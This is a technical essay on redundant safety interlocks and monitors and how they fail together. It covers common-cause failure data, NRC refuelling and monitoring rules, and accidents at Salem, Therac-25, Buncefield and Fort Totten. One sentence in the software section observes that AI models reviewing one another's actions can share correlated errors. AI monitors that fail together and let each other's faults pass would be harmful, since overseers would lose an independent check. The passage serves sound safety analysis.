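A third case, at Arkansas Nuclear One 2, resembles the tank more closely. The plant's protection system acted when two of its four channels tripped, and each of two power divisions supplied two channels. The plant's analysis correctly showed that a channel that trips on a falling value will trip if it loses power, because the loss registers as a fall, but it omitted that a channel that trips on a rising value cannot trip without power. If one division failed while technicians had bypassed a channel on the other for maintenance, only one rising-value channel would still work, and the automatic start of containment isolation, containment spray and emergency feedwater could fail.

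The plant could at first leave a channel in bypass for at most 48 hours. In 1995, partly because of the mistaken analysis, the NRC extended this limit to the next cold shutdown. Staff discovered the error in October 1996 and restored the 48-hour limit as a temporary measure. A high-level switch also trips on a rising value, so a tank with two switches needs the same check. If a switch without power sends the same signal as one in an empty tank, a power cut could disable both channels while the screen shows nothing wrong.

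### When an interlock and a monitor share parts

The same reasoning applies if the second layer is a gauge and an operator instead of another switch. Suppose the switch channel has its PFD of 0.0088, and an operator with a working gauge would fail to stop an overfill one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, both occur on 0.00088 of demands. Now suppose that the switch and the gauge use the same level sensor, and that half of the switch channel's dangerous faults are in that sensor and mislead the gauge as well. The chance that both layers fail becomes

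0.0044 + 0.0044 × 0.1 = 0.0048

This is more than five times as high. The operator now prevents fewer than half of the overflows that the interlock would miss, instead of nine in ten. The one-in-ten and one-half figures are made up, but the three gauge alarms that failed together at Buncefield did depend on a single measurement in this way.

Separate sensors can still fail together if the same people maintain them. Chatri and colleagues note that redundant components share a maintenance procedure and often a maintenance crew, and they recommend having different people test and maintain them. They examined 142 events with signs of poor safety culture and found that staff actions or an inadequate procedure caused about 77% of them. If a technician sets both a switch and a gauge from the same wrong reference height, the two would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

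Neglect can also cause redundant channels to fail together. NRC's *Technical Specifications for Anticipatory Trips* considered reactor trips that act early in a disturbance but that the official safety analysis does not rely on. Some older plants had no formal requirement to test these trips, and inspectors found that those plants often did little or no maintenance on them. NRC assumed that both channels of such a trip would fail on one demand in 100, compared with one in 10,000 for the other trips. The first figure was a judgement informed by talks with the inspector who had raised the issue, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But the mechanism is plausible wherever an owner regards one layer as a backup, because someone who trusts the gauge has less reason to spend money on testing the switch, and vice versa.

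Software can easily give safety channels a shared cause of failure by accident. One controller may run the trip, drive the display and sound the alarm. Ma and colleagues distinguish faults that defeat redundant copies of a program from faults in a digital system that affect many components across the plant. They want analysts to model the second kind explicitly rather than account for it with a factor like β. For the first kind, identical programs given the same input will make the same logical error, so β for such errors is close to 1. The same concern applies to AI models that review one another's actions if their errors are correlated.

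The databases have very little on interlocks and monitors that fail together, because they mostly group events by type of component. The international project has recently begun to collect events that cross these groups. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists shared maintenance teams, procedures, parts, cooling water and control systems among the possible links. So far, Chatri and colleagues count nine such events, none of them complete. This small number is not evidence that interlocks and monitors fail independently.

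### Rare events, missing reports and new software

Some published estimates are based on almost no data. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and Kvarfordt had four common-cause events in 15 years, and the 90% range for α₂ is 0.0017 to 0.026. For the turbine-driven pumps that supply emergency feedwater, the first version of the report gave an α₂ of 0.006 for failure to start, based on about 60 independent failures and no common-cause events. But most of the plants had only one such pump, which cannot fail together with another. Excluding those plants in a later version left no failures of either kind, and α₂ rose to 0.02, which is just the general starting estimate.

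Records of common-cause failures are becoming scarcer. The American database recorded about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. Better maintenance may explain much of the decline, but less thorough reporting would produce the same pattern in the counts. Ma and colleagues expect estimates to become harder to make and think a new method may be necessary.

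Reporting also varies. Chatri and colleagues warn that one country may require reports of minor impairments that another does not. Ma and Kvarfordt exclude from their estimates all events in which a device's setpoint, the value at which it acts, had moved outside its allowed range, although this was one of the most common types of common-cause event. A small shift may be harmless for a pressure relief valve, but it might not be on the example tank, where the trip is only 8 centimetres below the top.

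A fault also enters a database only after someone finds it. The channels at Arkansas Nuclear One 2 had a design weakness in how they responded to a loss of power, but a count of the plant's failures made before October 1996 would have missed it.

The oldest data, the Westinghouse estimates, are the least useful for new software because they come from circuit cards, relays and breakers in service between 1984 and 1995. For digital control equipment, the international database has only ten events in 59 group-years. Five of them were complete failures, compared with 8% of events across all components. The sample is far too small to support a comparison between its rate of complete failures, one in 12 group-years, and the overall rate, which is about 100 times lower. Chatri and colleagues plan to use these events for qualitative lessons. In fiscal year 2024, NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory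 to explore whether operating experience could yield common-cause estimates for digital systems. That work was still under way when Ma and colleagues described it in July 2026.

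## What nuclear and industrial rules accept as a substitute

The failure databases contain little data on interlocks and monitors that fail together, but engineers have still had to decide whether one may replace the other. Safety rules record their decisions. A rule shows what specialists accepted for particular equipment after weighing accidents, costs and what operators can manage. It cannot show how many accidents the requirement prevented, because nobody runs a matching set of plants without it. Rules are therefore most useful as evidence where their writers gave reasons, or had to choose what operators should do while a device is out of service.

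The technical specifications of American nuclear reactors do both. They are the part of a reactor's licence that lists the equipment that must work and the actions operators must take when it does not. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications General Electric BWR/4 Plants* is a template for one family of boiling-water reactors, with an accompanying volume that explains the reasons for its requirements. Revision 5 appeared in September 2021, and NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* web page still listed it in August 2026. Only the licences are binding, but the Browns Ferry plant's licence pages, NRC's *Refueling Equipment Interlocks*, contain the same instructions for a failed interlock as the template.

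### Refuelling a boiling-water reactor

To refuel the reactor, a crew opens the vessel and moves fuel assemblies with hoists on a platform that travels over the core. Control rods stay in the core and absorb neutrons to prevent criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Accidental criticality during refueling could cause a burst of power that damages fuel and releases radioactive material.

The refuelling interlocks act on where the platform is, whether a hoist is carrying a load, and whether every control rod is fully in. They stop the platform from carrying fuel over the core if any rod is out, and stop operators from withdrawing a rod while the platform is over the core with fuel. The core is designed to stay subcritical with any single rod withdrawn, so a "one-rod-out" interlock stops operators from selecting a second rod while another is out. The switches have some margin built in.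 Those on the platform open before it reaches the vessel, early enough to allow for its momentum if the power fails, and those on the hoists open at less than the weight of one fuel assembly in water.

None of these sensors measures neutrons. That is the job of the source range monitors, four small detectors that operators can position in the core to show the neutron level when it is very low. A shut-down core always contains some neutrons, and each can start a short chain of fissions. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, the total is proportional to

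1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The core goes critical when k reaches 1. The total is 10 times the source at k = 0.90, 20 times at 0.95 and 100 times at 0.99. Each time the count doubles, the gap between k and 1 has roughly halved. The interlocks' "all-rods-in" permissive would be the same at all three values, much as the tank's high-level switch gives one signal for many levels. The count is an imperfect measure of k because it also depends on how close the fuel is to the detector, but an unexpected rise gives the crew a reason to stop.

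NRC requires two working monitors during ordinary refuelling, one in the quarter of the core where the crew is working and one in a neighbouring quarter that contains fuel, because changes in the neutron level are local. The plant's accident analyses explicitly assume that the interlocks work but assume nothing about the monitors, which NRC describes as having "no safety function". NRC still requires them alongside the interlocks because nothing else gives an on-scale reading of the neutron level during refuelling. This requirement is hard to explain unless NRC doubted that the analyses covered every error a crew could make. For example, the interlocks cannot detect which assembly is on the hoist or whether it belongs in the position below.

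The monitors must also show a minimum count rate, which an older NRC plant specification set at three counts per second. Without a minimum, a reading of zero could mean either a very quiet core or a dead detector. The current template waives the minimum only while a monitor's quarter of the core holds at most four fuel assemblies, all next to the monitor, an arrangement that cannot go critical even with a control rod out.

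### What operators may do when one is missing

The template's instructions for equipment that is out of service amount to a list of approved substitutes.

| Out of service | Required action |
|---|---|
| Refuelling equipment interlock | Immediately stop moving fuel in the vessel with the affected equipment, or block all rod withdrawal and then verify that every rod is fully in |
| One-rod-out interlock | Immediately stop withdrawing rods and start inserting every insertable rod in cells that contain fuel |
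| Indicator that a rod is fully in | Stop fuel movement and rod withdrawal and insert the rods, or insert the affected rod, disarm its drive and confirm its position another way |
| Required source range monitor, during refuelling | Immediately stop altering the core and start inserting every insertable rod in cells that contain fuel |
| Required source range monitor, with the reactor shut down and the vessel closed | Within an hour, insert all insertable rods and set the mode switch to "shutdown", which blocks withdrawal |

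A crew may keep loading fuel without the normal interlock only if it puts another block in place and checks the rods' actual positions. Watching the neutron monitors more closely is not an approved substitute. Working interlocks also cannot replace a missing monitor while the crew is changing the core.

In the last row, unlike the others, NRC accepts an interlock in place of monitoring, even if the operators have no neutron reading. With the vessel closed, nobody can move fuel. With the rods in, the core is in its least reactive state, and the block prevents the one remaining action that would change this quickly. The interlock can replace the monitor because the plant is already in a safe state and the rules have removed the reasons for leaving it. During refuelling, by contrast, each assembly moved changes the core.

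An older NRC plant specification follows similar reasoning for repairs that require several rods to come out. Staff could bypass the one-rod-out interlock for a rod only after removing the four fuel assemblies around it. Every other rod had to be fully in or have its own surrounding fuel removed, the source range monitors had to be working, and staff had to verify these conditions at least once a day. Removing the fuel provided most of the protection the interlock normally gives, since a rod with no fuel around it has little left to control.

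The interlocks themselves need monitoring. The template normally calls for functional tests of the refuelling equipment interlocks every seven days, although a plant may set its own interval through an approved programme. NRC attributes the seven-day interval to "engineering judgment" and considers it adequate because staff have other indications of the interlocks and their inputs. The interval therefore assumes that staff can observe some of the conditions the interlocks respond to. Engineering judgment is weaker evidence than a calculation from failure data, so the seven-day interval should not be treated as a measured optimum.

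Some tests resemble a real demand more closely than others. Under the older specification, staff could hang a weight as heavy as a fuel assembly on each hoist, position the platform and withdraw control rods. The current template also accepts a simulated signal fed into the logic, but a test that uses one could miss a hoist switch that no longer responds to weight.

The template distinguishes two faults in the indicators that signal to the interlocks when a rod is fully in. An indicator that fails to signal "in" only stops the work, so operators don't have to test for this. An indicator that would still signal "in" with the rod out would defeat the interlocks, so operators check that the signal disappears each time they withdraw a rod. The NRC counts an indicator with this second fault as failed even while the rod is in and the signal is correct.

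These rules give less guidance on several failures at once. In a 1980 letter about the specifications, NRC explained that they address single outages, with few exceptions, because the possible combinations are too numerous. General provisions have to cover the rest. The table therefore shows what specialists accepted when one layer was missing. Readers cannot simply combine its rows to work out what specialists would accept if an interlock and a monitor both failed from a shared cause.

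### When people would be too slow

Rules demand automatic action where operators could not respond in time. According to GE Nuclear Energy's *Position on NRC Regulatory Guide 1.97, Revision 3* (1988), coolant escaping through a 0.1-square-foot hole in a pipe inside the drywell, the space around the reactor vessel, typically raises the pressure there to the shutdown limit in three to five seconds. That is too little time for anyone to diagnose the leak and respond reliably. After the largest breaks, automatic systems shut the reactor down, and pumps refill it before the operators have to do anything. No accident in the plants' original design basis requires an operator to control the reactor's power.

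American regulations also require an automatic backup in case the normal shutdown system fails. In boiling-water reactors, this backup includes a separate way to insert the control rods and a system that automatically shuts off the pumps circulating coolant through the core, which lowers the reactor's power. Even with a perfect display, an operator could not act as quickly as these devices in the first seconds.

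Regulatory Guide 1.97, the NRC's guidance on instruments for use during and after an accident, nevertheless calls for displays. It sorts the instruments into five types by purpose. Type A instruments guide manual actions that no automatic system performs. Type B instruments, which include neutron flux monitors, show whether the plant is achieving its safety functions. Operators do not need the flux reading to shut the reactor down, but they need some way to check whether the automatic shutdown worked. The other three types cover the barriers that contain radioactive material, the operation of individual systems, and releases.

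The guide also put neutron flux in Category 1, its strictest class. The instruments needed redundant channels and safety-grade power supplies, and reactor owners had to show that the instruments could survive an earthquake and the heat, humidity and radiation of an accident. The instruments also had to measure down to a millionth of one percent of full power. Most boiling-water reactors had equipment that did not qualify, and their owners objected.

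### The dispute over neutron monitoring

GE Nuclear Energy, writing for the Boiling Water Reactor Owners' Group, based the owners' case on ten representative events, including pipe breaks, a dropped control rod and several failures to shut down. For each event, the engineers assumed that every neutron monitor failed after the event began, then worked out what the operators would see and do.

Operators could usually confirm shutdown from the control rod position indicators. If these failed too, other readings would usually show whether the power was high. For example, if the valves on the steam lines to the turbine closed and no rods went in, several relief valves would be discharging steam into a pool of water, and the operators would know that the reactor was still running. They would inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, and would know when to stop without the flux reading because the procedures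 specify how much to inject.

A partial shutdown is more difficult. If only some rods went in and the power fell, the operators might not be able to tell whether it was above or below about 3%, the level at which the procedures call for stronger measures. The procedures require them to assume that it is above, which in effect makes the loss of information fail-safe. The operators might then inject boron unnecessarily and face a long clean-up, but GE Nuclear Energy concluded that this would not endanger the plant.

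According to the report, a neutron reading can show that the reactor is shut down now, but not that it will stay shut down as it cools, because the water's effect on the chain reaction changes with temperature. Rod positions are a better guide to whether it will stay shut down. A boiling-water reactor with all its rods in stays subcritical under all conditions, but a pressurised-water reactor may also need boron in its coolant, and the owners accepted that neutron monitoring after an accident matters more for pressurised-water reactors.

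The NRC staff rejected the owners' proposal in January 1990. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* did not dispute the ten analyses. The staff objected that the analyses covered only anticipated events, while the guide was also meant to help operators with events nobody had anticipated. The staff thought it virtually impossible to predict such sequences or to show that they were implausible. The owners' proposed range, which started at 1% of full power, would have excluded the low readings that could give the earliest warning of an unexpected return towards criticality. Flux was also a direct measurement, whereas the alternatives were indirect and lagged behind it.

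The owners appealed, and the director of the NRC's reactor office sided with them in October 1992. In January 1993, NRC's *Post-Accident Neutron Flux Monitoring Instrumentation for Boiling Water Reactors* accepted the owners' criteria for existing plants. Operators could infer the reactor's power from other instruments, although some inferences would need more than one reading. The relaxation did not cover managing accidents with severe core damage, which NRC left to a separate programme. New reactors still had to meet the original criteria.

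I think the staff's argument is too broad on its own, because the possibility of an unforeseen event could justify almost any instrument. But the owners' argument is only as reliable as their list of events. The director did not refute the staff's point about unknown sequences, and NRC gave no technical reason for holding new plants to a stricter standard. The cost of refitting old plants is a plausible explanation. The same analysis led to opposite decisions within three years, so the final rule is better evidence of what regulators considered a reasonable expense than of how much safety the better monitors would have added.

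The existing plants kept their neutron monitors, so the decision did not replace monitoring with an interlock. NRC and the owners agreed that each redundant channel should have its own uninterruptible power supply. The decision required the monitors to withstand less severe conditions, on the grounds that other measurements of the plant could take their place.

### Backups for digital protection

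In digital protection systems, an error in identical programs can also cause the same failure in every channel. The NRC's 1993 policy requires applicants to analyse what would happen if such a failure coincided with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail from the same cause. This backup may perform the same function or another that gives adequate protection, and it may be automatic or, where there is enough time, manual.

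The policy also calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the protection computers and different in design, so a second automatic system alone is not enough. If the computers fail together, operators must still be able to see the plant's condition and start the critical safety functions themselves. In 2023 the Commission allowed applicants to use risk analysis to decide how much diversity they need, but it kept a requirement for independent displays and manual controls.

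### Showing that protection is off

Regulatory Guide 1.47 deals with a simpler problem, that operators may not know someone has switched off a protective system. The guide calls for an automatic indication in the control room, for each affected safety system, when staff bypass part of it or deliberately make it inoperable. This applies if they can expect to do so more than once a year while the system has to be available. For rarer cases, operators must be able to switch the indicator on by hand.

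The indicator covers only deliberate bypasses, so it shows a known condition to people who might not have heard about it, such as the next shift. It does not reveal a dangerous undetected failure. A similar lamp for planned bypasses at Buncefield would not have lit when a test lever dropped by accident, unless someone had also fitted a sensor to the lever. A dark lamp shows that nobody has reported a bypass, which people could easily mistake for evidence that the protection works.

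IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, goes further by requiring operator displays to show when a protective function has acted, when it is in bypass, when a fault has reduced its redundancy, and when a loss of power affects safety. The plant must set a maximum time for each bypass and may keep running during it only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

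For the fuel tank, the compensating measure might be an operator who watches the gauge while a technician works on the high-level switch. By the earlier figures, the switch and the operator both fail on 0.00088 of demands if they are independent. During a bypass only the operator is left, who fails on 0.1 of demands. One day of bypass a year raises the yearly average by about 30%, to 0.00115, and thirty days raise it roughly tenfold, to 0.009. An attentive operator can cover a short bypass, but relying on one routinely would lose nearly all the benefit of the switch.

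The standard also requires plants to proof-test the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve or other final element, using written procedures. Technicians may test the parts separately. Plants must record the results and review the test interval based on experience.

IEC 61511 requires enough separation between the safety system and ordinary process control to preserve the safety system's integrity. If one device serves both, and its failure could create the need for protection and disable that protection at the same time, the owner has to show that the overall risk is acceptable. Where the plant's response to a detected fault depends on an operator answering an alarm, the standard treats that alarm as part of the safety system, so the plant cannot take credit for the operator's response unless the alarm equipment is tested.

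### How doors in series hide a fault

Machine guards show how a fault can escape even a design that checks itself. Suppose that a machine has three doors, and each door's switch has two contacts, A and B, that close when the door is shut. To save wiring, the builder runs one circuit through all the A contacts and another through all the B contacts. A safety relay lets the machine run only if both circuits are closed, and it compares them to detect faults. A fault at door 2 can then develop as follows:

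1. Contact A at door 2 sticks closed. While the door is shut, the contact is supposed to be closed, so nothing looks wrong.
2. A worker opens door 2. Circuit B opens but circuit A does not. The relay stops the machine and, because the circuits disagree, refuses to let it restart.
3. The worker shuts door 2, finds that the machine will not start, and tries door 1. Both contacts there work, so both circuits open together.
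4. The worker shuts door 1, and both circuits close. The relay has now registered a normal opening and closing, so it clears the fault and allows a restart.
5. Later, contact B at door 2 sticks as well. Somebody opens the door, neither circuit changes, and the machine keeps running.

The relay works correctly at every step. Its inputs combine the states of three doors, so it cannot detect that the successful test at door 1 is unrelated to the fault at door 2. If door 1 is already open when someone opens door 2, both circuits are open, so the relay detects no disagreement and no warning appears.

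Engineers call this "fault masking". ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, requires designers to consider it, and ISO/TR 24119 (2015) gives a method that limits the diagnostic coverage a designer may claim for switches in series. The limit depends on the number of doors and how often people open them, because each extra door in use is another opportunity to clear or conceal a fault. The usual remedies are to wire each switch to its own monitored input, or to use switches that test themselves and turn off their own outputs when they find a fault. With separate inputs, the relay would compare contact A at door 2 only with contact B at door 2, so opening door 1 could not reset the fault.

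## Accidents in which a failed interlock went unnoticed

When the interlocks on a machine's three doors are wired in series, opening one door normally can hide a fault at another. Something similar happened at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983. The automatic shutdown failed, but this went unnoticed because operators successfully shut the reactor down by hand. Accident investigations are a good source on such faults because investigators reconstruct what people could have noticed beforehand, which failure databases rarely record.

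### Salem: a manual shutdown that hid a failed automatic one

Salem's protection system monitored the plant for conditions such as low water in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. When a reading crossed its limit, the system cut the current to an "undervoltage" attachment on each of two breakers. A latch in the attachment should then have released and opened the breaker. Opening either breaker was enough to shut the reactor down. The manual switch in the control room also energised a separate coil, which opened the breakers by a different mechanism.

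On 22 February, operators tripped the reactor by hand during a routine startup at 20% power. The protection system had also sent an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker opened until the operators acted. According to the NRC, the review afterwards concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor by hand, and it missed the failure of both breakers. *Fission Stories #106*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety, cites the NRC's finding that control room indications and computer data showed the failure, but workers did not realise it and restarted the plant.

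Three days later, at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell to the trip limit and again neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. NRC records that this second failure led people to realise what had happened on 22 February. The fault had therefore gone unnoticed for at least three days, and perhaps longer, because the cause was gradual. The latches in both attachments were binding, which NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Because of this common-cause failure, the second breaker gave no protection when the first one failed.

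After the first shutdown, the rods were in the core and the reactor was safe, as they would have been if the automatic system had worked. Only the order of events revealed the failure, so someone had to compare the time of the automatic signal with the time the breakers opened, and the reviewers were trying to answer a different question. Because a failure can be missed in this way, Jin and colleagues would count a demand on a safety system as a test only if a thorough inspection follows it.

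In July 1983, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* told the owners of all operating reactors to address the reliability of their trip systems and their general management. There was less agreement about the remedy. NUREG-1000, NRC's study of the wider implications, attributed the events to poor maintenance and management, but its principal fix was a second, different shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting that NRC recorded, W. Kerr asked how this fix matched the problem. The question is fair, because people who neglect one system may also neglect another. But the same people had maintained the manual means of shutdown, which worked both times, so Salem provides some evidence that a different mechanism helps even when maintenance is poor.

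### Therac-25: the interlocks that had hidden a software error

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam would cause a massive overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

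In the Therac-25, switches sent the turntable's position to a computer, and software controlled whether the beam could fire. The earlier Therac-20 also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a change completed within that time. The machine fired with a mixture of the two settings, then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202 ordered. The patient had received a huge overdose, but the intense beam had saturated the radiation detectors, so they gave a low reading. The operator was used to minor malfunctions and pressed the key to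 proceed, which gave the patient a second dose. She could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Three weeks later, the same message appeared during another patient's treatment. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out the sequence of keystrokes that caused it and found that it depended on typing speed.

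A physicist at the University of Chicago later found the same error in the Therac-20. New students there edited the settings in unusual ways, and the machine's fuses and breakers had been tripping since it arrived, sometimes three times a week. Because the hardware prevented any harm, the software error looked like an electrical nuisance. AECL removed those hardware interlocks in the Therac-25, so the same error could injure patients. The absence of injuries on the Therac-20 was evidence about the program and hardware together, not about the program alone.

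A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked part of the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter had 256 possible values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable out of place.

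AECL's eventual corrections included both kinds of protection: a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor that showed the operator where the turntable was.

### Buncefield: two layers that staff had reason to distrust

The problems with the tank gauge and high-level switch at Buncefield predated the accident. Contractors had fitted the switch on 1 July 2004 without its padlock, apparently because they thought the padlock only prevented tampering. Any later test could have left the switch disabled, so the fault may have been present for up to 17 months. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, people on the site knew by early April 2004 that the tank's previous switch was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months before a replacement arrived. Another busy petrol tank had operated for at least nine months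 with no high-level switch.

The gauge gave more warning, sticking 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called the contractor, who never properly identified the cause. Supervisors logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Each repair got the gauge working again, which removed the immediate reason to investigate.

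The flat reading was easy to miss on the night of the explosion. The control room's only screen for the gauging system could fully show just one tank at a time, and the window for the overflowing tank was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The supervisors also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

The supervisors could have detected the stuck gauge from the flow rate in the pipeline, but they had no access to that measurement. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. At those rates, between 1,400 and 2,300 cubic metres entered the tank between the gauge sticking and the overflow. The tank held about 6,000, so it must have been roughly 62% to 77% full when the gauge stuck. With the flow rate, the supervisors could have calculated that the tank was gaining 9 to 15% of its capacity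 every hour while the gauge showed no change.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes a function in the gauging system that compared the intended movement of fuel with the actual change in level and could raise an alarm if they differed. Staff had apparently not set it up correctly for the tank that weekend. The COMAH Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only as a feature of later versions of the system. The two accounts may refer to different functions, but neither describes a working comparison on the night.

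The faults were discovered only when tanker drivers and passers-by noticed a cloud of petrol vapour. They alerted staff, who sounded the fire alarm at 06:01, about 24 minutes after the overflow began. The alarm also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

### Fort Totten: a train that disappeared from its track circuit

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the cause to the interlock that was supposed to keep trains apart. The following account comes from its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

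The interlock divided the line into sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sent an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrived, the receiver energised a relay and the control system treated the section as vacant. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the relay dropped and the system slowed or stopped any train behind. A power cut or a broken wire would have the same effect, so the design was fail-safe against loss of the signal.

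The train detection system was not fail-safe against a false signal. An amplifier in the equipment room was producing unwanted pulses, known as "parasitic oscillation". These travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, where they resembled the signal from the rails, so the relay could stay energised with a train on the track. Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced a component beside the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. When investigators tested the equipment, it detected trains at 30% and 60% power but not at 55%.

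Over those five days, almost every train went undetected while crossing the section. An undetected train received no speed command, which its equipment treated as a command to stop. Trains usually had enough momentum to coast into the next section, where the control system detected them and restored their speed. Drivers were used to brief losses of speed commands in heavy traffic, so nobody reported a problem.

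On the afternoon of the accident, one train entered the section at about 25 miles an hour, although the system allowed 45. At the same rate of braking, a train going 45 would have needed more than three times the distance to stop. This train stopped entirely within the 738-foot section, and its driver assumed he was waiting for the train ahead. The control system had briefly stopped the train behind him, but 39 seconds later it commanded that train to go 55. The trains collided less than a minute later. A curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until the second driver had too little time to brake.

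The crew that replaced the component had noticed that the section was "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and vacant with no train present. They stayed to watch two trains and thought the system had detected both, but recorded data showed that it had missed the first. The maintenance centre opened a work order that morning, but nobody acted on it. Within about a day, other technicians did a routine test in which they connected the rails near the transmitter to imitate a train's wheels, and the relay dropped as it should. They also saw the section flickering, but took the successful test as evidence that it was safe.

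Controllers had a display of the whole line and received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of them. Because of the volume, Metro had classified these alarms as minor, and the software cleared each one after a minute if nobody acknowledged it. It was also unclear what controllers were supposed to do about such an alarm. NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

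Metro came close to having the same accident in 2005. In the tunnel near Rosslyn station, a track circuit failed to detect two stopped trains in succession, and the drivers behind them made emergency stops about 50 feet and 20 feet short. An engineer discussing a different fault learned of this only because he overheard someone mention the emergency braking. He and his colleagues replaced every component of the circuit without establishing the cause. During the Fort Totten investigation, tests of the old Rosslyn equipment found the same kind of oscillation. Archived data also showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, almost 17 years before anyone noticed.

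### Which tests would have found the faults

In all four cases, the interlock could pass some plausible check while being unable to do its job.

| Case | A check it could pass | A check that could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Salem | Shut the reactor down with the manual switch | Send only the automatic signal and confirm that both breakers open |
| Therac-25 | Enter ordinary treatments at an ordinary pace | Edit the settings quickly, and attempt many set-ups with the turntable out of place |
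| Buncefield | Raise the test lever | Lift the switch's weight with the lever as the technician left it |
| Fort Totten | Imitate a train near the transmitter | Imitate a train in the middle of the section |

Fort Totten is the clearest case for a better proof test. After the 2005 near-collisions, Metro's engineers issued a bulletin requiring technicians to test the middle of each section as well as the transmitter end. NTSB interviewed five technicians and one supervisor about the bulletin, and none of them knew of this requirement. The leader of the crew that replaced the component said they had tested three points. NTSB doubted that the middle was one of them, because the circuit consistently failed there when investigators tested it.

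Testing the components separately would not have exposed the fault. All 15 safety-critical relays that investigators tested met their specifications, as did the components beside the rails. The voltage and frequency measurements in the manufacturer's maintenance procedure would not have revealed the false signal either. Simulating a train in the middle of the section would have exposed the fault, even if no one knew about parasitic oscillation. This is a strong argument for testing the whole function under conditions close to a real demand.

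At Salem, a test of the automatic signal alone could have found the binding latches, but a latch that binds only some of the time can pass such a test. More frequent tests would give the fault more chances to appear. *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983) provided material on test frequency for the NRC's decision about restarting the plant. Another defence is to replace worn parts before they fail. NRC staff initially thought that all the potential contributors to the failure were related to age and that a new device should work properly.

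More frequent tests would have done little for the Buncefield switch, because technicians could leave it disabled after a test. The next test would not reveal the mistake, since raising the lever set off the alarm circuit even if the lever had been hanging in the disabled position. If technicians leave the switch disabled after one test in 100, and it stays disabled until the next test, this adds about 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand. That is more than the 0.0088 calculated earlier for a channel with a perfect yearly test. Testing monthly instead of yearly does not reduce this contribution, because each test is another opportunity for the mistake. Changing the design works better, and after the explosion the manufacturer added a pin that prevents the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

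The Therac-25 errors were harder to find by testing. If each test with the turntable out of place has one chance in 256 of hitting the moment when the program skips its check, 50 independent tests have only about an 18% chance of exposing the error. A tester who knew about the counter could produce the failure at will, but would have little need to test for it. Reading the program or keeping an independent hardware interlock protects against such errors better than repeating ordinary treatments does.

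### Where a second measurement was needed

At Fort Totten, the controllers' display and the interlock used the same track circuits, so a train missing from one was liable to be missing from the other. The display was therefore not an independent check on the interlock, although the layout of the control room would have made automatic protection and human monitoring look like two separate layers.

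Records of past track occupancy could reveal faults that the current readings could not. A train cannot leave one section of track without entering another, so a train that vanishes is evidence of a fault. The system that set the trains' speeds did not use past occupancy, so it could not detect that a train had vanished. Metro had a separate program that did use these records. It searched for any section that became vacant less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, because even a short train could not clear a section that quickly.

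Engineers had written this program after the Rosslyn near-collisions and recommended running it once a month on three hours of peak traffic. Managers said staff had been running it, but Metro had no documentation of this. Even if staff had run it every month, there was only about a one-in-six chance that a run would have fallen within the five days before the Fort Totten collision. A daily run would very probably have found the fault, since almost every train was triggering it. After the accident, Metro began checking the records twice a day, and the NTSB recommended analysing them in real time.

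The other cases needed different second measurements. Salem already had the necessary data and lacked only a comparison. At Buncefield, people elsewhere could see a flow measurement, but the supervisors filling the tank could not. The Therac-25 directly measured the dose, the quantity that mattered most, but the overdose overwhelmed the detectors and made the reading badly wrong. Even a direct measurement can therefore fail when it is needed. The turntable's position was a useful second measurement for that machine because an intense beam would not affect it.

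### When the backup becomes the normal control

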